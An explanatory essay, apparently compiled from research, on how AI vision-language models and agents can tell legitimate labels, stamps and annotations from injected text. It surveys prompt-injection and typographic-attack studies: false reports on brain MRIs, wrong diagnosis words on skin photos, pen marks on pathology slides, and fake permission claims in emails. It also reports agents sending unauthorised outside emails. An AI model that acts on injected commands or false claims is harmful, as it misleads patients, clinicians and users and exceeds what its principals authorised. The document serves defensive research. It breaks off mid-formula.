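# Telling legitimate labels, stamps and annotations in documents and images from injected text

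## What is embedded text, and why must a model read it?

Embedded text is writing, or any other meaningful mark, that reaches an AI model as part of an image or document rather than as a request the user typed. Examples include the date on a scanned letter, the axis labels of a chart, the total on a photographed receipt and the letter "R" on an X-ray. A model that handles such material has to read this text to do its job. But anyone who can add text to the page can also add false statements or commands. Injected text is embedded text that someone has placed to make the model act or answer against the interests of the people it works for, and it arrives in the same form as useful text.

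### Three marks on one X-ray

The additions to a chest X-ray might include the letter R near one shoulder, a patient's name in the corner, and a thin line across a shadow in the lung with "14 mm" beside it.

The letter is a side marker. The human body is roughly symmetrical, and a few people have their organs mirror-reversed, so the picture alone does not reliably show left from right. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* (Quinsten, Umutlu and colleagues, 2022) cites the case of a premature baby with a collapsed lung. The X-ray had no side marker, doctors opened the wrong side of the chest, and the baby died. SCoR, the professional body for British radiographers, expects a marker on every image unless there are exceptional circumstances. Its advisers reaffirmed this position, set out in *Use of anatomical side markers*, in 2024.

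Without the patient's name on it, an X-ray is hard to match to a person. Diagnostic Imaging's *Patient photos help detect radiograph label errors* describes an experiment in which ten readers looked at pairs of chest X-rays, one recent and one older. Some pairs deliberately combined X-rays from two different patients. When the readers had only the X-rays, they caught 12.5% of these mismatches.

Without the text "14 mm", a shadow on a scan can be measured only in pixels. The software in *Whole examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* can find the two ends of a measurement, but the distance each pixel represents changes whenever the operator zooms. To get millimetres, the software has to read the scale bar that the machine draws on the image.

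The law requires some images to include text. US federal regulations (eCFR), for example, require every mammogram to show the patient's name and a second identifier, the date, the view and side, the facility and the technologist. The text must be permanent and legible and must not cover the anatomy.

A model that ignores the text in an image often cannot get that information elsewhere. Hospitals keep scans in a format called DICOM, which stores the picture with header fields for details such as the patient's name. Albera, Colarieti and colleagues (2026) note in *Technical architecture for integrating vision-language models with DICOM viewers* that most vision-language services accept only flat images such as JPEGs. Their viewer drops the header when it exports an image, and it can draw markers and measurements into the picture. These become burned-in annotations, which are embedded text stored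 as pixels, so nobody can switch them off or read them as separate data.

Ultrasound staff add many marks and notes directly to the image pixels when they make a scan. Bunnell, Hung and colleagues (2024) report in *BUSClean* that a single breast scan may carry measuring crosses, the position of the examination, notes on the patient's symptoms and the machine's settings. In their clinical collection, the file header alone was not enough to identify which scans had such additions. The pixels usually also show whether the left or right breast was scanned, the location on an imaginary clock face and the distance from the nipple.

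### How a model reads a picture

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its core is a language model, which works on tokens, short pieces of text that are each converted into a list of numbers. It writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. To handle images, engineers add two more networks. A vision encoder converts the image into numerical features, and a small connecting network puts those features into the same format as text tokens. *CWCD* (Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026), which uses such a model to draft chest X-ray reports, calls the converted features "visual words".

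According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2 models cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 visual tokens, so each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. The R on the chest X-ray could fit inside one of these squares and would then share a token with the shoulder behind it.

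The model then joins the visual tokens and the user's words into one sequence. In the notation of Srivastava and colleagues, *v* stands for the visual tokens, *u* for the text tokens and *r* for the report so far. At step *t* the language model receives

concat(*v*, *u*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁)

and calculates from it how probable each possible next token is. No term in this expression stands for an author. The radiographer's marker, the machine's overlay and a line that a stranger added last night are all somewhere in *v*.

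Some models receive special tokens that mark where an image begins and ends, though *LightOnOCR* (2026) removes the end-of-image token for simplicity. These tokens separate the picture from the typed request, but they don't show who wrote the words inside the picture. The software around the model can make the source of those words even less clear. Albera and colleagues' viewer sends images with the user's message, so any text on them arrives along with the doctor's question.

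Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into machine-readable characters. A separate program can do this first, and a developer can then paste the characters into the model's prompt. Bunnell and colleagues used such a program to extract scan positions from ultrasound images when preparing training data. Alternatively, the model can read the image itself, without a transcript. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) traces this process inside several models. The text has to be extracted from the visual features and passed into the language processing, at a depth that depends on how the designers connected the two. The two methods have started to merge, since the OCR program in *LightOnOCR* is itself a small vision-language model that writes out a page as continuous text in reading order.

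Transcribing a document can remove evidence that a person would use to judge the source of its text. A clerk looking at an invoice sees that the total is printed and that somebody has added a new account number in ballpoint. A plain transcript shows both in identical characters. A model that reads the image directly has more evidence, because the pixels also show the ink, but the input has no separate field marking the number as a later, handwritten addition.

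### The main kinds of embedded text

The usual kinds differ in who normally writes them.

- Device overlays come from a machine, like the time in the corner of a security-camera picture. They can be faint. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* mentions dates and times on chest X-rays that a person checking by hand may easily miss.
- Handwritten notes come from whoever had the paper and a pen: a corrected dose on a printed form, or "leave with neighbour" on a delivery slip.
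- Stamps record that an office has done something. "PAID" on an invoice is the familiar case.
- Captions explain a picture to its readers, like the line under a newspaper photograph or the title above a chart on a slide. The author or an editor writes them.
- Watermarks lie across the content and give its status or owner, such as a pale "DRAFT" over a contract or an agency's name over a sample photograph.
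- Signs were already in the scene when someone took the photograph: a shop name, a speed limit, a board reading "road closed".

This sorts text by its form, which is easy to copy. Anyone with an image editor can add a stamp or a convincing overlay. There are also more opportunities to inject text now that models work as agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues, writing for the network company Cisco, list some of the places where agents encounter text from strangers. An agent that operates a browser sees advertisements and pop-ups, one that processes documents reads insurance claims and receipts, and one with a camera sees whatever people have put in front of it.

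### Prompt injection and typographic attacks

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions in the content a model processes, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described the attack the day after Riley Goodside published examples. In one example, a sentence inside a passage to be translated made the language model GPT-3 print something else instead of the translation.

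David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score a CV. The applicant has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. A database can keep commands and stored data strictly apart, but David C explains that a language model has no such boundary inside its prompt, because it only predicts the next token from everything before it.

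Telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that the trick stopped working once a new standard, adopted in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel. Vision-language models have a similar weakness because the request and the picture still share one sequence.

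A typographic attack places misleading words in a picture so that the model answers from the words instead of from what the picture shows. The words need not be a command. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) describes such attacks that redirect the answer while leaving the object in question unchanged. If the words are a command, the attack is also a prompt injection, and Balakrishnan and colleagues call the combination typographic prompt injection.

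Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that written words could make CLIP, an OpenAI system that matches pictures with descriptions, mislabel objects. In the best-known case, shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" for an iPod. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* notes that the attack needs only pen and paper. Two years later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that attackers could inject prompts through outside content, such as web pages and emails, without any access to the user's conversation. They also built an early example that hid the prompt in an image.

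The note on the apple contained a false claim, while the hidden line in the CV contained a command. A model can resist one and still be manipulated by the other.

### Two ways to go wrong

Wrongful following means believing or acting on embedded text that is injected or false. An attacker can cause it, but so can a radiographer who puts the wrong side marker on an X-ray. Wrongful discarding means ignoring or deleting embedded text that was legitimate and needed.

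| | The model uses the marker | The model ignores the marker |
|---|---|---|
| The marker is right | Correct: the report names the right side | Wrongful discarding: the report has lost evidence of the side |
| The marker is wrong | Wrongful following: the report names the wrong side | Correct: the false mark has no effect |

A model that uses all embedded text never discards a good marker, but it also accepts every bad one. Ignoring all embedded text avoids the bad markers but discards the good ones too. To use only the good markers, the model, or somebody working with it, has to find out which ones are good, and a wrong R looks exactly like a correct one.

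Quinsten and colleagues checked 2,892 knee X-rays and found 11 with the wrong side marker and 37 with none, which leaves 2,844 with the correct one. Ignoring every marker would have meant losing those 2,844 correct markers to avoid 11 mistakes. That loss might be acceptable for a front view of a knee, because the position of the fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg, usually shows whether the knee is the left or the right, but nothing else in the picture can replace a patient's name.

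Those 11 wrong markers were honest mistakes, scattered by chance. An attacker would choose the invoice or scan where a false mark would help them, so a low rate of honest mistakes is a poor measure of the danger on that page. It doesn't show that trusting everything is the safer rule.

Narrower rules about which text to ignore also fail. If the model ignores only text that gives instructions, it will miss the "road closed" board in a photograph when the user asks whether the route is open, and it will still call the apple labelled "iPod" an iPod. If it instead ignores every label that could affect its answer, it will sometimes discard the information the user asked for. Lu and colleagues observe that a question may depend on such text, for example the wording of a sign or a value on a chart.

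## What makes a piece of embedded text legitimate?

Calling a label or stamp legitimate can mean different things, such as that the right author wrote it or that it is true, and a text can have either quality without the other. The table separates five such properties. For each one, the last column gives an example of a text that lacks only that property.

| Property | Meaning | A text that lacks only this property |
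|---|---|---|
| Origin | The person or machine that appears to have written the text did write it | A radiographer borrows a colleague's R marker, with the colleague's initials on it, and puts it on the correct side |
| Integrity | The text has not changed since its author finished it | A program rewrites a radiologist's "14 mm" as "1.4 cm" when it saves the scan |
| Authority | The writer may direct this task, or inform it on this point | A supplier writes "approved" on its own invoice, which the customer's finance manager has in fact approved |
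| Accuracy | What the text states is true | A radiographer mistakenly puts an R on an X-ray of a left knee |
| Relevance | The text bears on the user's request | A security camera prints the correct time on a picture, and the user asks what colour the car is |

Faults in origin and integrity can be harmless. The borrowed marker still shows the correct side, and 1.4 cm is the same length as 14 mm. The mistaken R has no fault in origin, integrity, authority or relevance, but it could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong leg.

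The writer of a piece of text may have authority over some of the points it makes and not others. A supplier may state the amount due and where to send it, but has no standing to state that the customer has agreed to pay. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested whether AI agents make this kind of distinction. In each of 100 invented email threads, a colleague asked the agent for two things. The agent's user had authorised one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, which was to email someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that outside emails needed their sign-off, GPT-5.2 still sent the email in 12% of the threads, and the other two models never sent it. The threads involved no attacker; the agents treated permission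 for one request as permission for the other.

### Commands and claims

Whether embedded text is legitimate depends mainly on its accuracy if it makes a claim, and on its writer's authority if it gives a command. A command such as "turn right" is neither true nor false, so accuracy does not apply to it.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, compares two advertisements that an agent might meet while shopping for a flight. Both offer a ticket for £100. The first adds an order to ignore the seller's competitors, even cheaper ones. The second adds a promise to refund 90% of the price after three days, and contains no order for a filter to find. The agent should probably buy the second ticket if the promise is true, but the user loses money if it is a lie, and the wording is the same either way. Schlichtkrull calls the false version an attack by content.

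Grammar is a poor guide to whether embedded text is legitimate. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, point out that a recipe's "bake at 350°F" is an instruction from a stranger, and that a cooking assistant is useless without it. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, consider a document containing an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. That instruction is content to summarize if the user asks for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

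### What "treat it as data" leaves out

AI companies commonly tell their models to treat embedded text as data rather than instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives images, attachments and quoted text no authority by default. Any instructions in them count as information unless the user or developer gives that content authority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has nearly the same rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them.

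This rule works well for commands. It has the model treat a hidden instruction in a CV to approve the applicant as a fact about the CV, and that fact is quite informative.

The rule that a model should treat embedded text as data does not protect against false claims, because the model is supposed to use the information in that text. Suppose a user asks which account an invoice should be paid into, and a fraudster has replaced the account number. The model treats the number as data and reports the fraudster's account.

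In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a model whether a website comment is spam. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a statement, addressed to language models, that it is relevant and not spam. OpenAI classifies this as malicious instructions, but the statement is a claim. A model could refuse to take orders from the comment and still believe the claim, but it has to disbelieve the claim to answer correctly.

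In addition to the rule, OpenAI tells its models to consider how far they can trust a source, and Anthropic asks its models to be sceptical of unreliable websites. Judging sources is a separate task, and a model can follow the rule perfectly but still fail at it.

Schlichtkrull measured how models handle the second part. He wrote 60 fictional attacks, ten in each of six fields such as finance and charity, and asked 19 models whether to include each misleading document in a summary for the user. On average they included 88.6%. The most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4, included 61.7%. In this test, evidence about a document's origin lowered the average more than evidence about its accuracy. Adding a critical note about the source reduced it to 15%, while adding a sentence that refuted the document reduced it to 39%. Adding both reduced it to about 5%.

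The improvement is probably overstated. All 60 documents were attacks, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score, and the figures do not measure how many true documents the warnings would have led the model to reject. The corrections were also accurate and supplied in advance, whereas Schlichtkrull reports that the best automated fact-checkers are correct on only 60–65% of real claims.

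An agent that reads prices and reviews has to act on what it finds, which is why Schlichtkrull calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug". A model therefore cannot solve the problem of injected text by preventing documents from influencing its decisions.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, try to state exactly what resistance to such influence would mean. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the document and *J*(*q*, *d*) the model's decision. Let δ be an addition that does not change the correct answer, such as a sentence in a scientific paper praising the paper. They require that

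*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

where ⊕ means that someone has put δ into the document. A reviewing model should give the paper the same score with or without the praise. Qu and colleagues find that two prominent defences leave this condition unprotected. One, CaMeL, derives the agent's sequence of actions from the user's request alone. The other, TaskShield, checks each action against the user's goal. An inflated review score involves no unauthorised action, so neither has anything to stop.

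The condition fits empty praise better than a false account number. The correct answer to "where should the money go?" is the supplier's real account, whatever number is on the invoice, and the model needs outside knowledge to give that answer. If the correct answer is instead defined as what a careful reader would conclude from the invoice, the false number changes that answer, and the condition no longer applies. Either way, the model cannot recover the real number by reasoning better about the invoice.

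### "This invoice is already approved"

A claim in a document can have the same effect as a command. Suppose a company tells its agent to pay every approved invoice, and a supplier stamps "APPROVED" on a bill that nobody has approved. The agent reads the stamp as information that the company's condition for payment has been met, so it pays the supplier without following any instruction from the page.

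Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use a similar case, in which someone requests a travel refund by email and states that the head of department has approved it. Blocking all influence from outside text would prevent fraudulent refunds, but also those the head of department really had approved. The agent needs to know whether the approval exists, and it cannot determine that from the email.

They also tested whether software could spot such claims from their wording. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause, which was neutral in one email and in the other said that the user's assistant already had permission to act, for instance under company policy. They then ran two of Meta's injection detectors on the emails. The detectors had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random permission-claiming email as more suspicious than a random neutral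 one, so guessing gives 0.5. These scores are understandable because the detectors were trained to find commands, and the emails contained none of the usual signs of an attack. The text of an email alone also could not show whether the permission was real.

The invented permission made little difference to Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B. The model replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those that included it, even though the user had asked only for a summary.

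More carefully written claims had a much larger effect. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one AI model write emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and improve them in up to 15 rounds. The plain emails had made the assistant send an unauthorised message in 0.67% of cases, and the improved ones did so in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. In a typical success, the assistant accepted a false claim that its user had agreed, whereas with a plain email it had noticed that the sender was only asserting this.

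### Hard cases

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows three road scenes with the same sign, "TURN RIGHT". In the first, the sign guides a self-driving car around a roadblock, and a car that ignores it may crash. In the second, the sign has nothing to do with the journey, like a sign for a car park, and a car that obeys it leaves its route for no reason. In the third, somebody has put the sign up to send the car off a cliff.

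A model can't tell these signs apart by their wording. The only problem with the car park sign is that it is irrelevant to drivers who don't want to park, since its owner may well be entitled to direct those who do. The cliff sign has no authority, and it falsely implies that there is road to the right. A model that can see the cliff has a good reason to disobey the sign, but that reason comes from the rest of the picture. If the roadblock and the cliff are both hidden round a bend, the first and third scenes may look the same.

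A label can be wrong even when the person who applied it was honest. Quinsten and colleagues found knee X-rays with the wrong side marker, and a technician can label a pathology slide with another patient's name. Nothing about the people who applied these labels would reveal the mistakes. Whether the author meant to deceive is therefore the wrong test of a claim, though it matters when deciding what to do about the author.

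One of the helpful messages that Chang, Xue and colleagues put in their test pictures is a notice that a microwave oven is out of use. If a visitor wrote such a notice after smelling smoke, the household's robot should leave the oven alone, even though the visitor has no right to give it orders. It helps to separate the authority to direct the robot, which hardly anyone has, from the authority to inform it of a fire risk, which almost anyone has.

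Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of any part of a user's message that claims, without proof, to come from the company running the service, but less wary if that text asks for more caution. The same approach makes sense for notices when obeying a false one would do little harm, as with a "do not use" notice on a microwave. It makes less sense when stopping is itself harmful, since a false notice on a working medical device could delay treatment.

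A genuine stamp can be out of date. Suppose a clerk stamps an invoice "PAID", and a week later the bank returns the payment. The stamp's origin and integrity are sound, because the clerk was entitled to apply it and nobody has altered it. It was accurate at the time but no longer is. "Payment sent 3 March" would have remained true, so a date makes a stamp safer to use, although the reader still has to find out what has happened since.

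Permission to follow embedded text can also become outdated if the text changes. OpenAI describes a user who tells a model to follow the instructions on a web page, unaware that an attacker has changed the page since the user last looked at it. The user did give the command, but authorised only the instructions that were there before the change.

### Three definitions in use

Researchers who build tests and defences have to decide which embedded texts count as legitimate. They have mainly judged this by a text's consequences, its origin and whether it agrees with the user's task.

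Chang, Xue and colleagues define legitimacy by its consequences. Text is helpful if a plan that takes it into account meets the safety constraints, even if the plan overrides the user's request. It is misleading if the plan departs from the user's intent or breaks a safety constraint. As written, the two categories overlap. If the user has said "drive straight on", the sign at the roadblock is both helpful and misleading, because turning is safe but departs from the instruction. The obvious fix is to read intent as the driver's purpose, which is to arrive safely.

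A harder problem is that the reader has to decide without knowing the consequences. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that this makes some errors unavoidable. In their proof, two situations give the agent exactly the same evidence, but acting is right in one and an attacker has faked the circumstances in the other. The agent cannot tell them apart, so it acts with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore wrongly follows the text in the faked situation with probability *p* and wrongly discards it in the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates always add up to 1, so no change to the policy can lower one without raising the other. Better evidence can do so, for example from asking the user or checking a record. The proof does not establish how often such pairs of situations arise in practice.

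The definition still suits a researcher labelling test pictures, who knows what following each sign would lead to. An agent could also use *expected* consequences. OpenAI recommends roughly this approach, in which the agent follows instructions that are clearly intended and low-risk, and asks first when they might be intended but could do serious harm. But to estimate the consequences of following a sign, the agent has to judge whether its author had authority and whether what it implies is true, so it still needs the other properties.

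A definition based on origin counts text as legitimate if it comes from a trusted source. This excludes the oven temperature in a recipe and most invoices, which come from outside the company. It also includes the R that a radiographer puts on an X-ray by mistake. OpenAI gives the example of an attacker altering a company's internal wiki, so that a page the user trusts contains an instruction for the model to switch off a security measure. Photographs are also difficult to classify by origin, since the user may have taken the picture while a stranger wrote the words in it.

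A text's origin should limit what the text can cause, but it does not guarantee that what the text states is true. A company can bar outside text from starting a payment, for example, and enforce that rule without judging what the text says. *The Devil is in the Context* takes this view, arguing that a trusted label does not make content harmless or authorise every instruction in it. Origin is still evidence of whether a claim is true, and often strong evidence. Nearly all the side markers on the knee X-rays, for instance, were correct.

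*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a detector for injected instructions, sorts inputs by whether they contain instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that agree with it, or no instructions. This lets through useful text that cruder detectors would block, such as a grammar tool's advice to use the active voice. But when the task is to pay an invoice, a fraudster's account number fits the task and contains no instruction, so it goes in the third group with ordinary information. The user's task is still a sensible standard for commands, which are what Jia and colleagues set out to detect.

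Embedded text can fit the assigned task and still add to it unnoticed. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five numbered problems and an optional challenge on the page. A sixth problem was hidden in the text layer. Both assistants solved it, Codex after writing that it was treating embedded notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions. Each assistant ran only once on each version of the quiz, so the results don't give a failure rate, but they show that an assistant can mistake a request that resembles the assigned work for part of it.

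Siu and colleagues combine origin with agreement. In their definition, an injection from outside content occurs when the agent follows an instruction from a source *s* and

*s* ∉ *S*ₐᵤₜₕ and *H*ₐ = 0

where *S*ₐᵤₜₕ is the set of authenticated sources and *H*ₐ is 1 if the resulting action serves the user's task and 0 if it does not. The oven temperature fails the first test but passes the second, so it is not an injection. An order to email out customer data fails both.

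Siu and colleagues' own cooking assistant example is a counterexample to the definition. While the assistant is ordering ingredients, the recipe page tells it to use a particular payment card. Paying serves the task, so *H*ₐ is 1 and the instruction is not an injection under the definition. Yet Siu and colleagues count this as a security violation, because only the user may choose the card. The answer may be to judge the choice of card separately from the purchase, because each decision needs its own authority.

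Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prefer to start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, which cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. In the travel refund example, the head of department's approval is one of the terms, so the same email can be legitimate or fraudulent depending on whether the approval is real. The theory doesn't tell the agent whether it is, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian want a separate part of the system to check such claims against records.

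## Do models believe the label over the picture in medical images?

When false text in a medical image contradicts what the image shows, vision-language models tend to follow the text, and in several experiments they did so almost every time. It is harder to say how often relying on a label is a mistake, because most labels on medical images are correct and doctors use them too.

### False reports on brain scans

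In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. They then repeated the question with a false radiology report visible in the image, and again with text that human reviewers could not see. The experiment took 27,000 model calls.

Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. The false-positive rate is the share whom it wrongly flags as ill, so the two add up to 1. On clean scans, the ten models had a median specificity of 0.59 and a median false-positive rate of 0.41, which is equivalent to clearing 59 of 100 healthy brains and flagging the other 41. The table scales the medians for each condition to 100 healthy brains.

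| What the model received | Healthy brains cleared | Healthy brains flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 59 | 41 |
| Scan with a visible false report | 0 | 100 |
| Scan with hidden text | 16 | 84 |
| Scan with hidden text, plus defensive instructions | 33 | 67 |

With the visible report, all ten models flagged every healthy brain. The median attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the model gave the attacker's answer) was 0.97. The hidden text had a lower median rate, 0.57, but is arguably more worrying because a radiologist checking the scan would see no reason for the false alarm.

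Akbasli and colleagues also tried instructions designed to make the models resist injected text, which lowered the hidden text's success rate from 0.57 to 0.44. In the table, the hidden text adds 43 false alarms per 100 healthy brains, and the instructions remove 17 of them. Even with these instructions, three of the models flagged every healthy brain.

The models were poor at this task to begin with. A model that raises a false alarm on 41 of 100 healthy brains gets little evidence from the image to weigh against a written report.

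### One wrong word on a skin photograph

Newer models did no better on a different task. In April 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026, *AI in Dermato-Oncology*) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 52 close-up photographs of skin lesions. Half were harmless moles and half were melanomas, as confirmed by laboratory examination of the tissue. Each model received each photograph three times unaltered and three times in each of three altered versions, which had one word naming the wrong diagnosis in the picture, in the data stored with the file, or in both.

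On the clean photographs, the models were right 58–62% of the time. With the false word, seven of the nine combinations of model and alteration produced no correct answer in 156 attempts, and the other two produced one and three.

A score near zero means the models were repeating the false word. Guessing would have scored about 50% on this set, and a word that only distracted the models should have pushed their scores towards that level.

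The rest of the output showed no sign of the error. The models also estimated details such as the patient's age and the lesion's place on the body, and their average accuracy on these fell only from 45.9% to 44.3%. Their stated confidence stayed level or rose slightly on average. Their diagnoses also became more consistent. A model changed its diagnosis between rounds for 15–25% of the clean photographs, but for at most 2% of the photographs with the false word. Someone who asked the same question three times and trusted only unanimous answers would therefore have accepted more answers for the manipulated photographs than for the clean ones.

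Güler and colleagues describe this as a worst case. Their attacker knew the true diagnosis of every lesion and always wrote the opposite, which few real attackers could do. They also tested the ordinary consumer websites, with no special instructions. But a misleading word can get into a picture without an attacker, for instance when someone screenshots a teaching slide with the diagnosis still on it.

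### How long the text stays on screen

In a video, a model can check a false label against many frames. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, used 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. The questions included whether bleeding was visible, whether a needle was still inside the patient and how skilfully the surgeon was working. The false label was a status line in the corner of the picture that gave a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues varied how long it stayed there, and in a separate condition they typed a false statement into the request instead. They ran each test three times. The table gives the share of correct answers.

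| False text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | o4-mini-high | Qwen 2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| In the first frame only | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| In the last frame only | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| In the first half | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Throughout | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Typed into the request | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Most clips lasted 30 seconds at 25 frames a second, so a single frame was one of about 750. Text in just one frame still reduced the number of correct answers from OpenAI's o4-mini-high by between a third and two fifths. The frame may have been a larger share of what the model received, since video services often sample only some of the frames. Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell far more with text in the first frame than in the last, while o4-mini-high did slightly worse with text in the last. For all four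 models, text in the first half of the clip caused most of the drop in accuracy seen with text throughout.

The bleeding clips are the most useful part of the study because the models could recognise bleeding well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on all ten clips with visible bleeding and 90% of the time on ten clips without it. A false status line lowered these figures to 77% and 67%. Being able to recognise bleeding therefore did not fully protect even the best model in the group, although it was still right more often than not. Qwen 2.5-VL dropped from 70% to 3% on the clips without bleeding. Making the text less conspicuous generally weakened its effect, but one discreet version misled o4-mini-high as badly as the obvious one.

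Zhang and colleagues then had the models describe the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. With the false text present, these descriptions were often wrong too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text corrupts the model's perception of the scene, not just its final answer. The evidence for that is thin, because the experiment recorded only what the models wrote, and a model can write a description that fits an answer it was already likely to give. Describing the scene first raised Qwen 2.5-VL's score on the verdict from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

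### Pen marks on pathology slides

All the text discussed so far was written by an attacker or stood in for an attacker's text. Pathology staff, however, mark glass slides with a pen to show where a tumour is, how many lymph nodes contain cancer or what to test next, and the scanner copies the ink into the digital image.

*A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, December 2024) measured how common this is. Five German pathology institutions each checked at least 100 randomly chosen cases. On average, 18.1% of the slides had pen marks, and two thirds of those had readable text, or roughly one slide in eight overall. In a large public research collection, the average was 11.6%, ranging from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. Someone may have cleaned or cropped those slides before publishing them.

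The researchers then gave Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o 42 slides with a true handwritten label, a false one or none. The models had to state how far a bowel tumour had spread, how many lymph nodes contained cancer, or which mutation a thyroid tumour had. Without labels, average accuracy on the three tasks was 52%, 31% and 64%. With false labels, all three models scored 0%. With true labels, both Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%.

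Some of the false labels should have looked wrong, because those for bowel tumours and lymph nodes were always at least two steps from the truth. The researchers had also asked the models to flag anything suspicious or contradictory. The mutation task was the only one in which the models flagged false labels more often than unlabelled slides.

The researchers also tested a much weaker clue than a handwritten diagnosis, which records somebody's opinion of the slide. They invented two hospitals, a "National Ovarian Cancer Center" and a "National Prostate Cancer Center", and put their logos on slides of ovarian and prostate cancer. Choosing the organ from five options, the models were right 18–43% of the time without a logo, 90–100% with the matching logo and 0–9% with the wrong one. The logo is some evidence, since a prostate cancer centre presumably handles mostly prostate slides. But it isn't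 based on the slide itself, so even a genuine logo could mislead the model.

The researchers repeated every test with an added instruction to look only at the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks, which brought the total to 3,888 observations. Accuracy with false labels and logos remained low, going from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and staying at 0% for GPT-4o. The models also kept using true labels despite the instruction, and GPT-4o's accuracy with them rose from 91% to 100%.

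The journal NEJM AI published a version of the study in 2025 as *Incidental Prompt Injections on Vision-Language Models in Real-Life Histopathology*, according to the EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre that led the work with the University Medical Center Mainz.

Many of the same researchers had earlier tested whether commands could make models overlook a visible cancer. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) made 594 attempts on four models, using images of 18 patients. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without an attack and 89% with one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%. Adding an instruction to behave ethically reduced the attacks' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other models.

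A defensive instruction helped one model resist commands to hide a cancer, but a different instruction hardly helped models from the same family resist false labels. A plausible reason, given in the pathology study, is that an order to ignore a tumour looks like misconduct, while a false label on a slide looks like any other label. But the two studies used different tasks and instructions, so they do not isolate the cause.

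Better instructions may have more effect on newer models. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) typed false preliminary notes beside chest X-rays. In 73 cases that GPT-5.5 had got right from the X-ray alone, the notes made it change 76.7% of its answers. Telling it that the image was the primary evidence made no clear difference, but telling it to prefer the image whenever the two disagreed reduced this to 41.1%. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with true notes, so the second instruction may also make the model reject notes that are correct.

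### Why relying on labels pays

A model can learn to trust labels simply because they are usually right. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. Let *a* be the chance that a model answers correctly from the picture alone, and *b* the chance that the label is correct, and suppose that the two kinds of error are unrelated. When picture and label disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the label is

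*b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)]

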